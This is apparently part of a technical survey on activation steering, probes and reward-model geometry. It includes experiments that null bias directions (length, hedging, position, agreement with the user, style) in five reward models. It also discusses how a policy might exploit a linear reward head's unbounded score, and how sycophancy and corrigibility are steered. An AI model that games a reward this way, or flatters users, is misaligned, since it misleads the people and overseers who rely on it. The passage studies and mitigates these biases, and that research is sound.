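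Even a perfect probe can make a poor steering vector. In Yao and colleagues' example of rescaled coordinates, probes and steering vectors respond in opposite ways to a change of units. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering method that accounts for this difference at a model's last layer.

At that layer, each token y has a vector g_y, and the model gives the token a probability P(y) proportional to e^(h·g_y). This rule is called the softmax. It gives every activation a second set of coordinates,

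φ(h) = Σ P(y)·g_y

which is the average token vector, weighted by probability. (This φ is unrelated to the kernel map in Curveball.) Park and colleagues argue that a probe's weights β belong to the space of these second coordinates. Ordinary steering moves to h + tβ, where t sets the strength. Dual steering instead finds the activation h′ whose second coordinates are φ(h) + tβ.

They derive this by finding the activation h′ that has the desired probe reading, β·h′ = c, and changes the token probabilities least, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original probabilities. The gradient of this divergence with respect to h′ is φ(h′) − φ(h). At the minimum, no movement that keeps the probe reading fixed can reduce the divergence, so the gradient must be parallel to β. This gives φ(h′) = φ(h) + tβ.

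For example, suppose the prompt is "He is my", and the only possible next tokens are "father", "mother" and "friend", with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The probe β = (1, 0) compares "mother" with "father" exactly. We start at h = (−2, 0) and want to raise the probe's reading from −2 to 2.

| | Activation | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (−2, 0) | 47% | 6% | 47% |
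| Ordinary steering | (2, 0) | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Dual steering | (2, 2) | 6% | 47% | 47% |

Both methods make "mother" about seven times as likely as "father". But ordinary steering also removes most of the probability of "friend", which has nothing to do with gender, while dual steering leaves that probability unchanged.

Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. Both kinds of steering reached the target concept, but dual steering changed unrelated outputs less. This advantage was smaller with difference-of-means vectors computed from activations. For several concepts, adding these vectors directly also kept the total probability of the relevant tokens steady, although the ranking of other tokens could change.

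The theorem assumes that the probe stays accurate far from its training data, and the experiments cover only the softmax layer and no safety traits. Even so, the theorem and experiments weaken the case for using steering results to infer that a feature is curved. In the example above, dual steering follows a curved path through activation space even though the concept is perfectly linear. A curved steering method can therefore beat a straight one when the feature isn't curved.

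This argument doesn't apply directly to a reward head, which has no softmax over tokens. The head outputs only the score, so a push along w has no other outputs at that layer to disturb.

### A direction that depends on the activation

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, propose something between a fixed vector and a method like Curveball. They add a quadratic term to the probe:

f(h) = hᵀQh + w·h + b

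where Q is a table of weights for products of pairs of coordinates. The probe's score rises fastest in the direction 2Qh + w, so they change the activation to

h + α(2Qh + w)

The direction now depends on h, but simply enough that the edit can often be built into the model's existing weights, adding no computation when the model runs. Zhu and Khalili prove that this isn't possible for smooth probes more complicated than a quadratic. It also doesn't work exactly for edits to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

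The quadratic term is useful when the two groups have different spreads. Suppose each group follows a bell curve in many dimensions, with averages μ₊ and μ₋ and covariance matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋, which describe how the group varies in each direction. The best quadratic probe then steers along

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − h) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − h)

This combines a pull towards one group with a push away from the other. If the covariances are equal, h cancels out and a fixed vector is enough. Neither group lies on a curve in this model, so a steering direction can depend on the activation even when the groups are not curved.

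On a test of truthfulness, Llama 2 7B gave true answers 41.6% of the time with the quadratic probe, 39.5% with a difference-of-means vector and 38.1% with a linear probe. When Zhu and Khalili replaced the quadratic probe's changing direction with its average, the figure fell to 38.6%, so the improvement came from letting the direction vary.

The quadratic probe also suppressed sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) about twice as strongly as the difference-of-means vector. Its gains on corrigibility and refusal were small. It steered refusal slightly better even though it classified prompts no more reliably than a linear probe, with 89–95% accuracy depending on the version, compared with 93%.

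### Curvature, context and mixed features

A fixed vector can fail because the feature is curved, because its direction depends on the context, or because the vector mixes several features. These causes need different remedies, and most of the experiments above can't distinguish between them.

If a model represents a trait along a curve, the right steering direction changes with the strength of the trait. The vector that makes a polite answer slightly rude might not make a rude answer ruder. To test this, researchers could grade responses on a scale, average the activations for each grade, and check whether the averages lie on a curve. Raval and colleagues couldn't do this for tones because their neutral responses scored 5 to 20 for the trait, their positive ones scored 90 to 100, and they had none in between.

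If a trait's direction depends on context, the trait may follow a straight line within each kind of prompt, with a different direction in each. Raval and colleagues clustered the activations for answers that resisted correction and computed a steering vector for each cluster. They found that these vectors differed considerably from the overall one and offer this as a reason why Curveball works, but one fixed vector per cluster might work just as well. Their main example is corrigibility in Llama, where straight steering beat Curveball, though they report similar patterns for other traits.

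A steering vector captures every feature that differs between the two groups of examples, not just the intended one. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so the prompt format strongly affected the direction. But all seven kinds performed about equally well on average, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Cleaner examples may therefore not be enough to make a behaviour steerable.

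Mixing may also explain why probes for correct answers transfer badly. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Training on several sets together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Joint training may have made the probe rely less on features specific to each set. But correctness could also have a different direction in each set, and the jointly trained probe could have added those directions together.

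None of these experiments used a reward model. In a reward model, mixing is probably the easiest cause to check. For example, a researcher who has computed a direction for sycophancy could recompute it from pairs of responses matched for length and tone. If the direction changes substantially, the original vector was partly measuring something other than sycophancy.

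## A worked example: a linear reward head reading a curved feature

A reward head computes one weighted sum, so a two-dimensional example worked by hand is enough to show how it treats a curved feature. The numbers in this example are invented, not measured in a reward model.

Suppose that t stands for the length of an answer, from t = 0 for very short to t = π for very long, and that all the answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model's last activation is

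h = (cos t, sin t)

so the answers lie on half a circle of radius 1. The reward head has weights w = (0, 1) and no constant, which gives

r = w·h = sin t

Very short and very long answers score 0, and a medium answer, at t = π/2, scores 1.

A real reward model could plausibly prefer medium-length answers, although length bias usually means favouring long ones. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. They did not measure the shape of the activations.

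### Why the bend helps the head

The reward sin t is linear in h but not in t, since it rises to the middle of the range and then falls. If the model stored length along a straight line, no choice of w would make medium answers score highest, because a weighted sum can't peak in the middle of a line.

On the half circle, a medium answer scores one point higher than a short or long answer, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 73% chance of winning either comparison. With w = (0, 3), the chance is 95%. On a straight line, the medium answer's score is exactly halfway between the other two, so if it beats short answers, it loses to long ones by the same margin. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each kind, and medium answers win equally often in both, training can do no better than to score every length the same and predict 50%.

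Training on preferences might create the bend. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives how each comparison changes the two activations. Gradient descent moves the preferred answer's activation along w and the rejected answer's by an equal amount in the opposite direction. If the activations start on a straight line at right angles to w, and medium answers win their comparisons, the middle of the line moves along w and the ends move the opposite way, forming an arch. The arch is an inference from the formula, and activations in a real network can't move this freely because they all depend on the same parameters.

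A non-linear head could also score medium answers highest if length lay on a straight line, because its score could rise and then fall along that line. But no head can give different scores to answers that the layers below represent identically. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, two of which have the same representation. Any head must score those two equally and predict a 50% chance for each, even though people prefer one of them two-thirds of the time. Something similar would happen here if the model stored only sin t, since very short and very long answers would then share a point.

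Dong and colleagues also describe a problem that a richer representation can't solve. In their example, people prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. Giving each response a single score can't reproduce that cycle. The bend allows medium answers to score above both short and long ones, but no shape would allow short to score above medium, medium above long, and long above short.

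### What a linear head can express

For a curve with coordinates h₁(t), h₂(t) and so on, a linear head gives

r(t) = w₁h₁(t) + w₂h₂(t) + … + b

The rewards it can express are therefore the weighted sums of the curve's coordinates, plus a constant. On the half circle, any w has the form R(cos t₀, sin t₀), so the reward is

r(t) = R·cos(t − t₀) + b

Changing t₀ moves the peak to any length. For example, with R = 1, b = 0 and the peak at 135 degrees, very short answers score −0.71, medium ones 0.71, fairly long ones 1 and very long ones 0.71. The score rises with length and then falls slightly, which roughly resembles the relation Zhao and colleagues found.

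However, the head can't make the peak narrower or add a second one. A larger R stretches the reward function vertically, but an answer 30 degrees from the peak always loses 13% of R. A narrower peak or a second peak would require a curve that bends into more dimensions, as the character-counting curve does. Coordinates such as cos 2t and sin 2t would give the head higher-frequency waves to combine, which is the advantage of bending that Modell and colleagues propose.

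The head can set the scores of only three lengths independently. No three points on the half circle lie on a straight line, so for any three lengths and any three scores, some choice of w and b gives those lengths those scores. The three scores then determine the score of every other length. The head could set only two scores independently if the feature lay on a straight line, and n + 1 if it lay on a curve that spans n dimensions.

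### A length probe that misses the preference

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether this reward model cares about length, and labels answers with t below π/2 "short" and the rest "long". If the lengths are evenly spread, the average activation is (0.64, 0.64) for short answers and (−0.64, 0.64) for long ones. The difference-of-means direction, scaled to length 1, is

v = (−1, 0)

The direction v is at right angles to w. Nulling v replaces each activation (cos t, sin t) with (0, sin t), which leaves every reward unchanged.

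The researcher now fits a second probe to check that the length information is gone. Both groups have the same average activation, (0, 0.64), and the probe finds no length information. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that for standard losses, a constant guess does as well as any linear probe if and only if every group has the same average activation. This is because replacing each activation with its group's average never raises a linear probe's average loss, and equal averages carry no information about the group.

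Nulling a difference-of-means direction makes the two averages equal because it removes the whole difference between them. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out this link between difference-of-means directions and erasure. The second probe was therefore bound to fail on these data, whatever the shape of the feature and whether or not the reward depends on length. Its failure is not evidence that the researcher removed a length preference.

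After nulling, each short answer shares its point with a long one, so no probe of any kind can tell the groups apart. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the theorem to polynomial probes, which also fail if the groups match in their spreads and higher moments, up to the polynomial's degree. Here the groups match in every moment. Yet the reward still runs from 0 to 1 depending on length.

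The problem comes from the labels. This head's score depends on whether an answer is medium or extreme, which a linear probe could read from the second coordinate. Splitting the answers into three equal ranges would have revealed this dependence, since the averages are then (0.83, 0.48), (0, 0.95) and (−0.83, 0.48), which don't lie on a line. Making all three averages equal removes both dimensions, so every answer then scores the same. In a real reward model, this would also remove any other feature that shares those dimensions.

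The right angle between v and w has a simple meaning. Because the head is linear,

w·(average h of long answers − average h of short answers) = average reward of long answers − average reward of short answers

So the angle only shows that the two groups score equally on average, and large differences within each group can cancel out.

Liu and colleagues measured a similar cancellation in eight real reward models. The mean cosine similarity between the reward head and the average difference between flawed and good responses was −0.05, ranging from −0.28 to 0.12 across models. The mean rose to 0.24 when they used only the pairs in which the model had scored the flawed response higher, so the average over all pairs had not shown a direction that the head rewards in some of them. Averaging pairs that the model ranked correctly with pairs it ranked incorrectly is enough to produce this cancellation,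 even without curvature.

### Rewards that no answer earns

Steering the activation can give misleading results in both directions, as these points show.

| Activation | How to reach it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A very short answer | 0 |
| (0, 1) | A medium answer | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | A very long answer | 0 |
| (0, 2) | Add w to a medium answer | 2 |
| (1, 1) | Add w to a very short answer | 1 |
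| (0, 0) | Average a very short and a very long answer | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | Add v to a medium answer | 1 |

Adding w to the medium answer doubles its reward, although no point on the curve scores above 1. There is no limit to this, since

r(h + c·w) = r(h) + c·|w|²

for any strength c, where |w| is the length of the vector w. Unless w is zero, a linear score has no maximum in an unbounded space. The head also gives no sign of when to stop, because the direction that raises the score fastest is w everywhere, including at the best real answer.

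Averaging produces the opposite error. The midpoint between the activations for a very short and a very long answer scores 0, while a real answer of medium length scores 1. A linear head scores a weighted average of two activations as the same weighted average of their scores, so no point on a straight line between two answers scores higher than the better answer. Along the curve from short to long, the reward rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Someone who steered in a straight line instead would see a reward of 0 throughout and might conclude that length has no effect.

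The last row shows a more ordinary use of a steering vector. The vector v points from short answers to long ones, but adding it to a medium answer leaves the reward at 1, whereas lengthening the answer itself until it is very long would cut the reward to 0. The head does output all these rewards for the given vectors, but they poorly predict how the reward model would score a different answer.

### Editing activations and choosing text

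In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model being trained) can affect the reward model's activation h only through the text it writes. Best-of-N is more restricted, because it only chooses among N answers the model has already written. A researcher with access to the activations can set h to any value.

In the example, every answer lies on the half circle, so the policy can never reach (0, 2). It scores highest by writing medium answers, which people preferred, so the head's unlimited score causes no reward hacking here.

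*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this difference. Texts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, and each gives a fixed model one activation at a given layer and token. Text can therefore produce only a countable set of activations in a continuous space. Under assumptions that fit common networks, adding a steering vector almost surely produces an activation outside that set. The theorem covers difference-of-means vectors as well as random ones.

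But it rules out only exact matches, and reward hacking doesn't require an exact match. Moving an activation by a distance d changes a linear score by at most |w|·d. If some strange text had an activation within 0.1 of (0, 2), it would score at least 1.9. Mishra and colleagues leave for later work the question of how close text can come to a steered activation. Real answers also differ in many ways besides length, so some may lie far from any curve fitted to ordinary answers.

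Raising a reward by editing an activation therefore does not show that a policy could obtain the same reward. Showing this requires finding text that produces that reward.

### A bound on the score

Many language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, rescale the last activation before the output layer. If the reward model in the example rescaled every activation to length 1, the point (0, 2) would become (0, 1) and score 1 again. The point (−1, 1) would become (−0.71, 0.71), the activation of a fairly long answer, and its reward would drop to 0.71.

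Rescaling works this well only because the example has two dimensions, where half of all the points at distance 1 from the centre lie on the curve. In thousands of dimensions, the points at distance 1 form a high-dimensional sphere and a curve covers almost none of it, so an edited activation can have a normal size and still be unlike the activation for any real answer.

The bound on the score can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues write the reward as

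r = |w|·|h|·cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between w and h. After training four reward models, they found |w| close to 1 in all of them. The size of h stayed within a narrow band in the two models for which they plotted it, at around 92 in the one based on Llama-3.2-3B. Its scores therefore can't go far beyond 92 in either direction. But a lead of only 5 points already means a predicted 99.3% chance of winning, so the bound leaves room for scores far higher than the preference data could justify.

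### Errors that stay on the curve

A reward head can also fail on perfectly ordinary text. Suppose the training data contain only answers from very short to medium length, and in every comparison people prefer the longer one. These heads all rank the training answers correctly:

| Head | Very short | Medium | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w = (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
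| w = (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The heads' predictions differ for answers longer than any in the data. If people prefer medium-length answers, the last head is badly wrong, because it predicts that a very long answer beats a medium one 73% of the time. A policy trained to maximize its reward would write longer and longer answers.

In principle, the training data could distinguish these heads, because they predict different margins. Between a very short answer and one at 30 degrees, the reward rises by 0.5 with the first head and by 0.13 with the last, so the longer answer should win 62% of the time under the first head and 53% under the last. Detecting such a small difference would take many comparisons, and a developer who only checked which answer each head ranks higher would miss it.

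Comparisons between similar answers also have less influence on training. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a comparison changes w in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two activations. On the half circle, a very short answer and a medium one are 1.41 apart, while two answers separated by ten degrees are 0.17 apart, so for the same error the second comparison changes w about an eighth as much. The paper also confirms in reward models that pairs with similar errors produce larger updates when their activations are further apart. Comparisons between answers close to the ideal length could locate the peak precisely, but they may therefore be among the slowest to affect the head.

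The very long answers that the last head overrates lie on the curve, at the same distance from the centre as all the other answers, so outlier detection that looks for activations far from the curve would not flag them.

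## Removing biases from five reward models one direction at a time

Nulling a direction often reduces a bias in real reward models, although nulling a length direction left every reward unchanged in the worked example. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried nulling on five reward models. It worked well for length, hedging and (in some models) position, but poorly for agreement with the user.

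Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They share a training procedure but start from different language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The fourth, from AllenAI, also starts from Llama 3.1 8B. These four score well on current benchmarks. The fifth, based on DeBERTa, is older and much weaker.

### The edit and its effect on the score

Fein and colleagues take the activation h at the last token, just before the reward head. They compute a difference-of-means direction from pairs of responses and scale it to length 1. Calling this direction p, nulling gives

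h_null = h − α(p·h)p

where α is the strength. This leaves a share 1 − α of the part of h that lies along p, so α = 1 removes that part, α = 0.5 halves it and α = 1.5 reverses it at half its size. To null several directions at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

In each hedging pair, one response puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before its answer, and the other states the same answer directly. In each length pair, both responses solve the same maths problem correctly, but one is much wordier.

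With a linear head, the score after nulling is

w·h + b − α(w·p)(p·h)

which is the old score minus a fixed multiple of the probe's reading. Changing the head's weights to w − α(w·p)p would do exactly the same, and *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the weights instead of the activation.

As in the worked example, nulling at full strength gives the two groups that define p the same average activation, and therefore the same average reward. The method is guaranteed to succeed on those examples, so the informative results are the ones on new questions and other kinds of text.

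### Length

The length experiment uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each problem, Fein and colleagues generated a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Wordy, before | Wordy, after |
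|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the correct answer was concise, so its 83.7% accuracy when the correct answer was wordy came from a preference for length. Nulling removed that preference and left the model unable to tell which answer was correct.

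The four newer models had the opposite bias, with accuracy 7.5 to 25 points lower when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Nulling cut AllenAI's gap from 25 points to 6 and the two Qwen models' gaps to about 3, but hardly changed Skywork-Llama's.

Fein and colleagues then applied the same direction, computed only from maths answers, to RewardBench2, a general benchmark on which a reward model must score a good response above several worse ones. DeBERTa's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. This is strong evidence that the direction also works on other kinds of text. However, a correlation near zero rules out only a steady trend, so the reward could still rise with length and then fall.

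Before nulling, the newer models' rewards correlated positively with length on RewardBench2, at 0.27 to 0.47, and nulling raised these correlations slightly. AllenAI's rose the most, from 0.369 to 0.441. Skywork-Llama's rose from 0.267 to 0.305, but the interval printed beside the second figure is 0.256 to 0.298, so one of those numbers must be wrong. Fein and colleagues interpret these rises as a partial correction of the penalty on long answers.

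The same models score wordy maths answers lower but long RewardBench2 responses higher. Extra length may be padding in a rewritten maths solution and useful detail elsewhere. Or the reward may peak at some middle length, as on the half circle, with most RewardBench2 responses shorter than the peak and 477-word maths solutions longer. The published figures fit either explanation, but only the second involves a rise and fall that a curve could produce.

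### Hedging and stated confidence

A reward model that can answer a question should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer. None of the five models came close to this order. Hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four question sets. After nulling, the penalty ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points across the models.

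On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Skywork-Llama originally scored a plain correct answer above its hedged version for 99.7% of the questions it could answer and 98.6% of those it couldn't. Nulling reduced these figures to 65.4% and 33.7%. The large fixed bonus for plain statements had hidden a smaller effect that depended on whether the model could answer the question.

All five models show this pattern when the question sets are pooled, but not all of them show it on every set. On multiple-choice maths, for example, Skywork-Qwen-8B still scores the plain version higher for 60.8% of the questions it got wrong. Another drawback is that Skywork-Llama now scores the hedged version higher on about a third of the MMLU questions it can answer.

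Nulling the hedging direction also shifted preferences between ordinary responses towards more uncertain ones, on average. In 257 RewardBench2 cases where nulling changed which response scored higher, GPT-5.1 gave the newly favoured response a mean uncertainty rating of 3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for the previously favoured one.

In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues varied the strength of the edit. They appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and noted which label the reward model scored highest. In a well-calibrated model, "high" should score highest mainly on questions where the model would have picked the correct answer anyway. They computed a direction for each label and nulled the three directions together. The table gives the rank correlation between the highest-scoring label and the model's correctness.

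| Model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Removing the direction at full strength (α = 1) more than doubled Skywork-Qwen-8B's calibration, but α = 1.5 destroyed it. The higher strength reverses the original preference among the labels, which may be enough to make the same label win almost every time. A straight feature would behave the same way, so this sensitivity to strength isn't evidence that the feature is curved.

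Both Llama-based models lost more than half of their calibration when the directions were nulled at full strength, evidently because those directions carried information about whether an answer was right. Halving the component instead helped AllenAI but made no measurable difference to Skywork-Llama. Developers therefore have to choose the strength separately for each model, using answers they know to be right or wrong.

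### Position in a list

Fein and colleagues also found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the position of the correct option. They moved it between A, B, C and D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. On the maths set, nulling reduced the standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa and from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI. It had little effect on Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (17.2 to 16.0) and almost none on Skywork-Llama (7.6 to 7.7).

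When the options appeared in a sentence instead, the accuracy gap between first and last place on maths fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points for DeBERTa and from 24.3 to 19.1 points for Skywork-Llama.

In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers nulled a direction for every position. This should make the four average activations coincide, whether they originally lay on a line, on a curve or at the corners of a tetrahedron. The bias that remains in Skywork-Llama is therefore unlikely to come from a bend in the path through those averages. It could come from an interaction between position and correctness, for instance if the model recognises a correct answer more easily when it comes first.

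### What the edits cost

Nulling lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst, even with several biases nulled together. The largest drops for a single model were around two percentage points, in DeBERTa and AllenAI. Fein and colleagues tested statistically whether the loss was smaller than five points, a lenient standard because the five best models on the benchmark are only about five points apart.

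Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't reflect changes in the size of the scores. When Fein and colleagues nulled position in Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average lead of good responses over bad ones shrank from 10.7 points to 6.9, while accuracy went from 85.4% to 85.3%. They interpret the narrower gap as a sign that spurious bonuses have gone. But the gap also affects training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that halving every score has the same effect in reinforcement learning as doubling the penalty for drifting from the original model. A policy trained on the edited scores might therefore look less biased only because training changed it less.

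Best-of-N sampling is unaffected by the scale of the scores, so it is a cleaner test. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each of 807 maths problems, and each reward model scored them. Nulling a length direction fitted on other problems raised the average accuracy of the top-scored answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models, which are more modern, each changed by at most 0.2 points, so nulling made little difference to them on these problems.

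On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Fein and colleagues computed a new direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. They then compared the responses picked with and without nulling, using a win rate that adjusts for length. In four models, the responses picked with nulling won 51.5% to 54.4% of the time. In AllenAI, they won only 46.2% of the time, even though nulling weakened the correlation between reward and length.

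Lamparth and colleagues report the same best-of-64 results in a follow-up. They suggest finding the cause of such a loss by repeating the test at edit strengths between 0 and 1. If a weaker edit beats the unedited model, the full-strength edit was too strong. If no strength does, the direction probably carried something useful.

Fein and colleagues also compared nulling with a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the score. The curve can account for a reward that rises and then falls with length. On AlpacaEval, this method reduced the average size of the correlation across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-N compares, it raised the average from 0.103 to 0.116, while nulling reduced it to 0.035. Holding the prompt fixed when measuring the bias seems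 to have mattered more here than allowing for a curve.

### Agreement with the user

In the sycophancy test, the user's message ends with a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is 12". Agreement is harmful if the model would have picked the right answer without the suggestion but gives the user's wrong answer the highest score. It is helpful if the user's correct suggestion changes the model's choice from wrong to right. The nulled direction is the average activation of responses that agree with the user minus the average for responses that disagree. These are the rates on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

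| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Helpful, before | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% | 64.6% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% | 30.2% | 65.9% | 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% | 17.7% | 35.9% | 16.0% |

Nulling reduced helpful agreement by more than it reduced harmful agreement in every row, and in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The worst case was AllenAI on multiple-choice maths, where harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

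Most of this follows from how the direction is defined. It separates agreeing from disagreeing and contains no information about whether the user is right. Subtracting a multiple of it from the score therefore makes every kind of agreement less rewarding. When the reward model is wrong on its own, the user's suggestion would have corrected it, so weakening agreement must also weaken the correction. This would happen even if agreement were a straight feature.

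### The style of particular models

Fein and colleagues also list a bias for or against text that resembles a particular language model's own as resistant to linear correction. To measure it, they calculated the probability that each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families assigns to a given response, relative to the other nine. If a reward model's scores correlate with this measure, the reward model assigns higher or lower scores to text that resembles that language model's own.

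The average absolute correlation was about 0.1, though some were much larger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 in DeBERTa to 0.37 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. DeBERTa's scores correlated at −0.23 with the measure for Gemma-2-9B. The squared correlation is the share of variation in reward ranks associated with style, which is roughly 1% for a typical language model and up to 14% for the largest correlation.

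They argue that style depends on the prompt and is too entangled with content for a linear probe to remove. That may well be right, but they don't report trying to null style. Their follow-up measurements, described next, give little support to the idea that style needs many directions.

### Removing a direction and probing again

Fein and colleagues looked for independent evidence with iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. A researcher fits a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, removes the direction it uses, and fits a second classifier to what is left. If the second classifier does no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), the first direction held everything a linear classifier could use. If it still does well, other directions also held information that separates the groups.

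| Groups compared | Model | AUC, first probe | AUC, second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy and concise | AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 0.509 |
| Wordy and concise | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 |
| Hedged and plain | Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.931 | 0.561 |
| One position and the rest | Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.935 | 0.524 |
| Harmful and helpful agreement | Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.771 | 0.455 |
| Harmful and helpful agreement | DeBERTa | 0.491 | 0.534 |
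| Styles | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.850 | 0.534 |
| Styles | Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.669 | 0.621 |

Removing one direction mostly eliminates the separation for length, hedging and position. The main exception is length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Style also falls to about 0.54 in four of the five models, so by this test it looks more like a feature with one weak direction than one with many. In the fifth model, Skywork-Llama, most of the separation for style remains.

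The first probes separate harmful from helpful agreement poorly, with AUCs between 0.491 and 0.771. Fein and colleagues conclude that the two kinds share a direction, which fits the damage that nulling does. But the reward models must distinguish them to some extent. On questions it could answer unaided, Skywork-Qwen-8B gave the user's suggestion the highest score 96% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 24% of the time when it was wrong. The model's score is a linear function of the activation, so a linear signal must exist, at least between answers to the same question. A probe that pools thousands of different questions could easily miss that signal.

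Neither outcome of this test shows whether a feature is straight or curved, because the half circle from the worked example would pass perfectly and a straight feature can fail. Suppose two groups have averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each is normally distributed around its average, with variance 1 in both coordinates and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The best linear classifier uses the direction (1, −0.5), because the second coordinate helps cancel noise in the first, and its AUC is 0.95. Removing that direction leaves part of the difference between the averages, so a second classifier still reaches 0.70. The 0.770 for length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B could therefore come from correlated noise around a single straight feature, or from several features, such as extra steps and extra headings, that all change when an answer gets wordier.

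### Whether the failures show curvature

Fein and colleagues divide biases into low-complexity and high-complexity according to whether a linear fix works on them. They say explicitly that this division is empirical and isn't a claim about whether the features are geometrically linear. They attribute the linear fix's failures to overlap, meaning that the direction of the bias also carries signals the reward model needs.

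The evidence favours overlap, which accounts for the loss of helpful agreement and for the lost calibration in the Llama-based models without requiring curvature. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues, which found that responses exploiting length and responses exploiting sycophancy lie in nearly the same region of a reward model's activation space. In that study, a detector trained on one kind of exploit also recognised the other.

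These experiments don't rule out curvature. Every direction except those for position and stated confidence came from only two groups of examples, too few to show a curve. For hedging, the researchers used one fixed phrase, so they had no range from mild to strong hedging in which a curve could appear. A successful linear fix doesn't reveal a feature's shape either, because it only has to remove the part of the feature that the head reads.

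Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no direct measurement of curvature inside a reward model. The closest work is an experiment by Nadaf (2026) in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models. Nadaf computed directions for six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and hedging, in an older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The reward changed linearly as Nadaf added between −2 and 2 units of each direction to the activation. Each unit of the agreement direction, for example, raised the reward by 1.002 points. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the concept is, at least locally, a linear direction.

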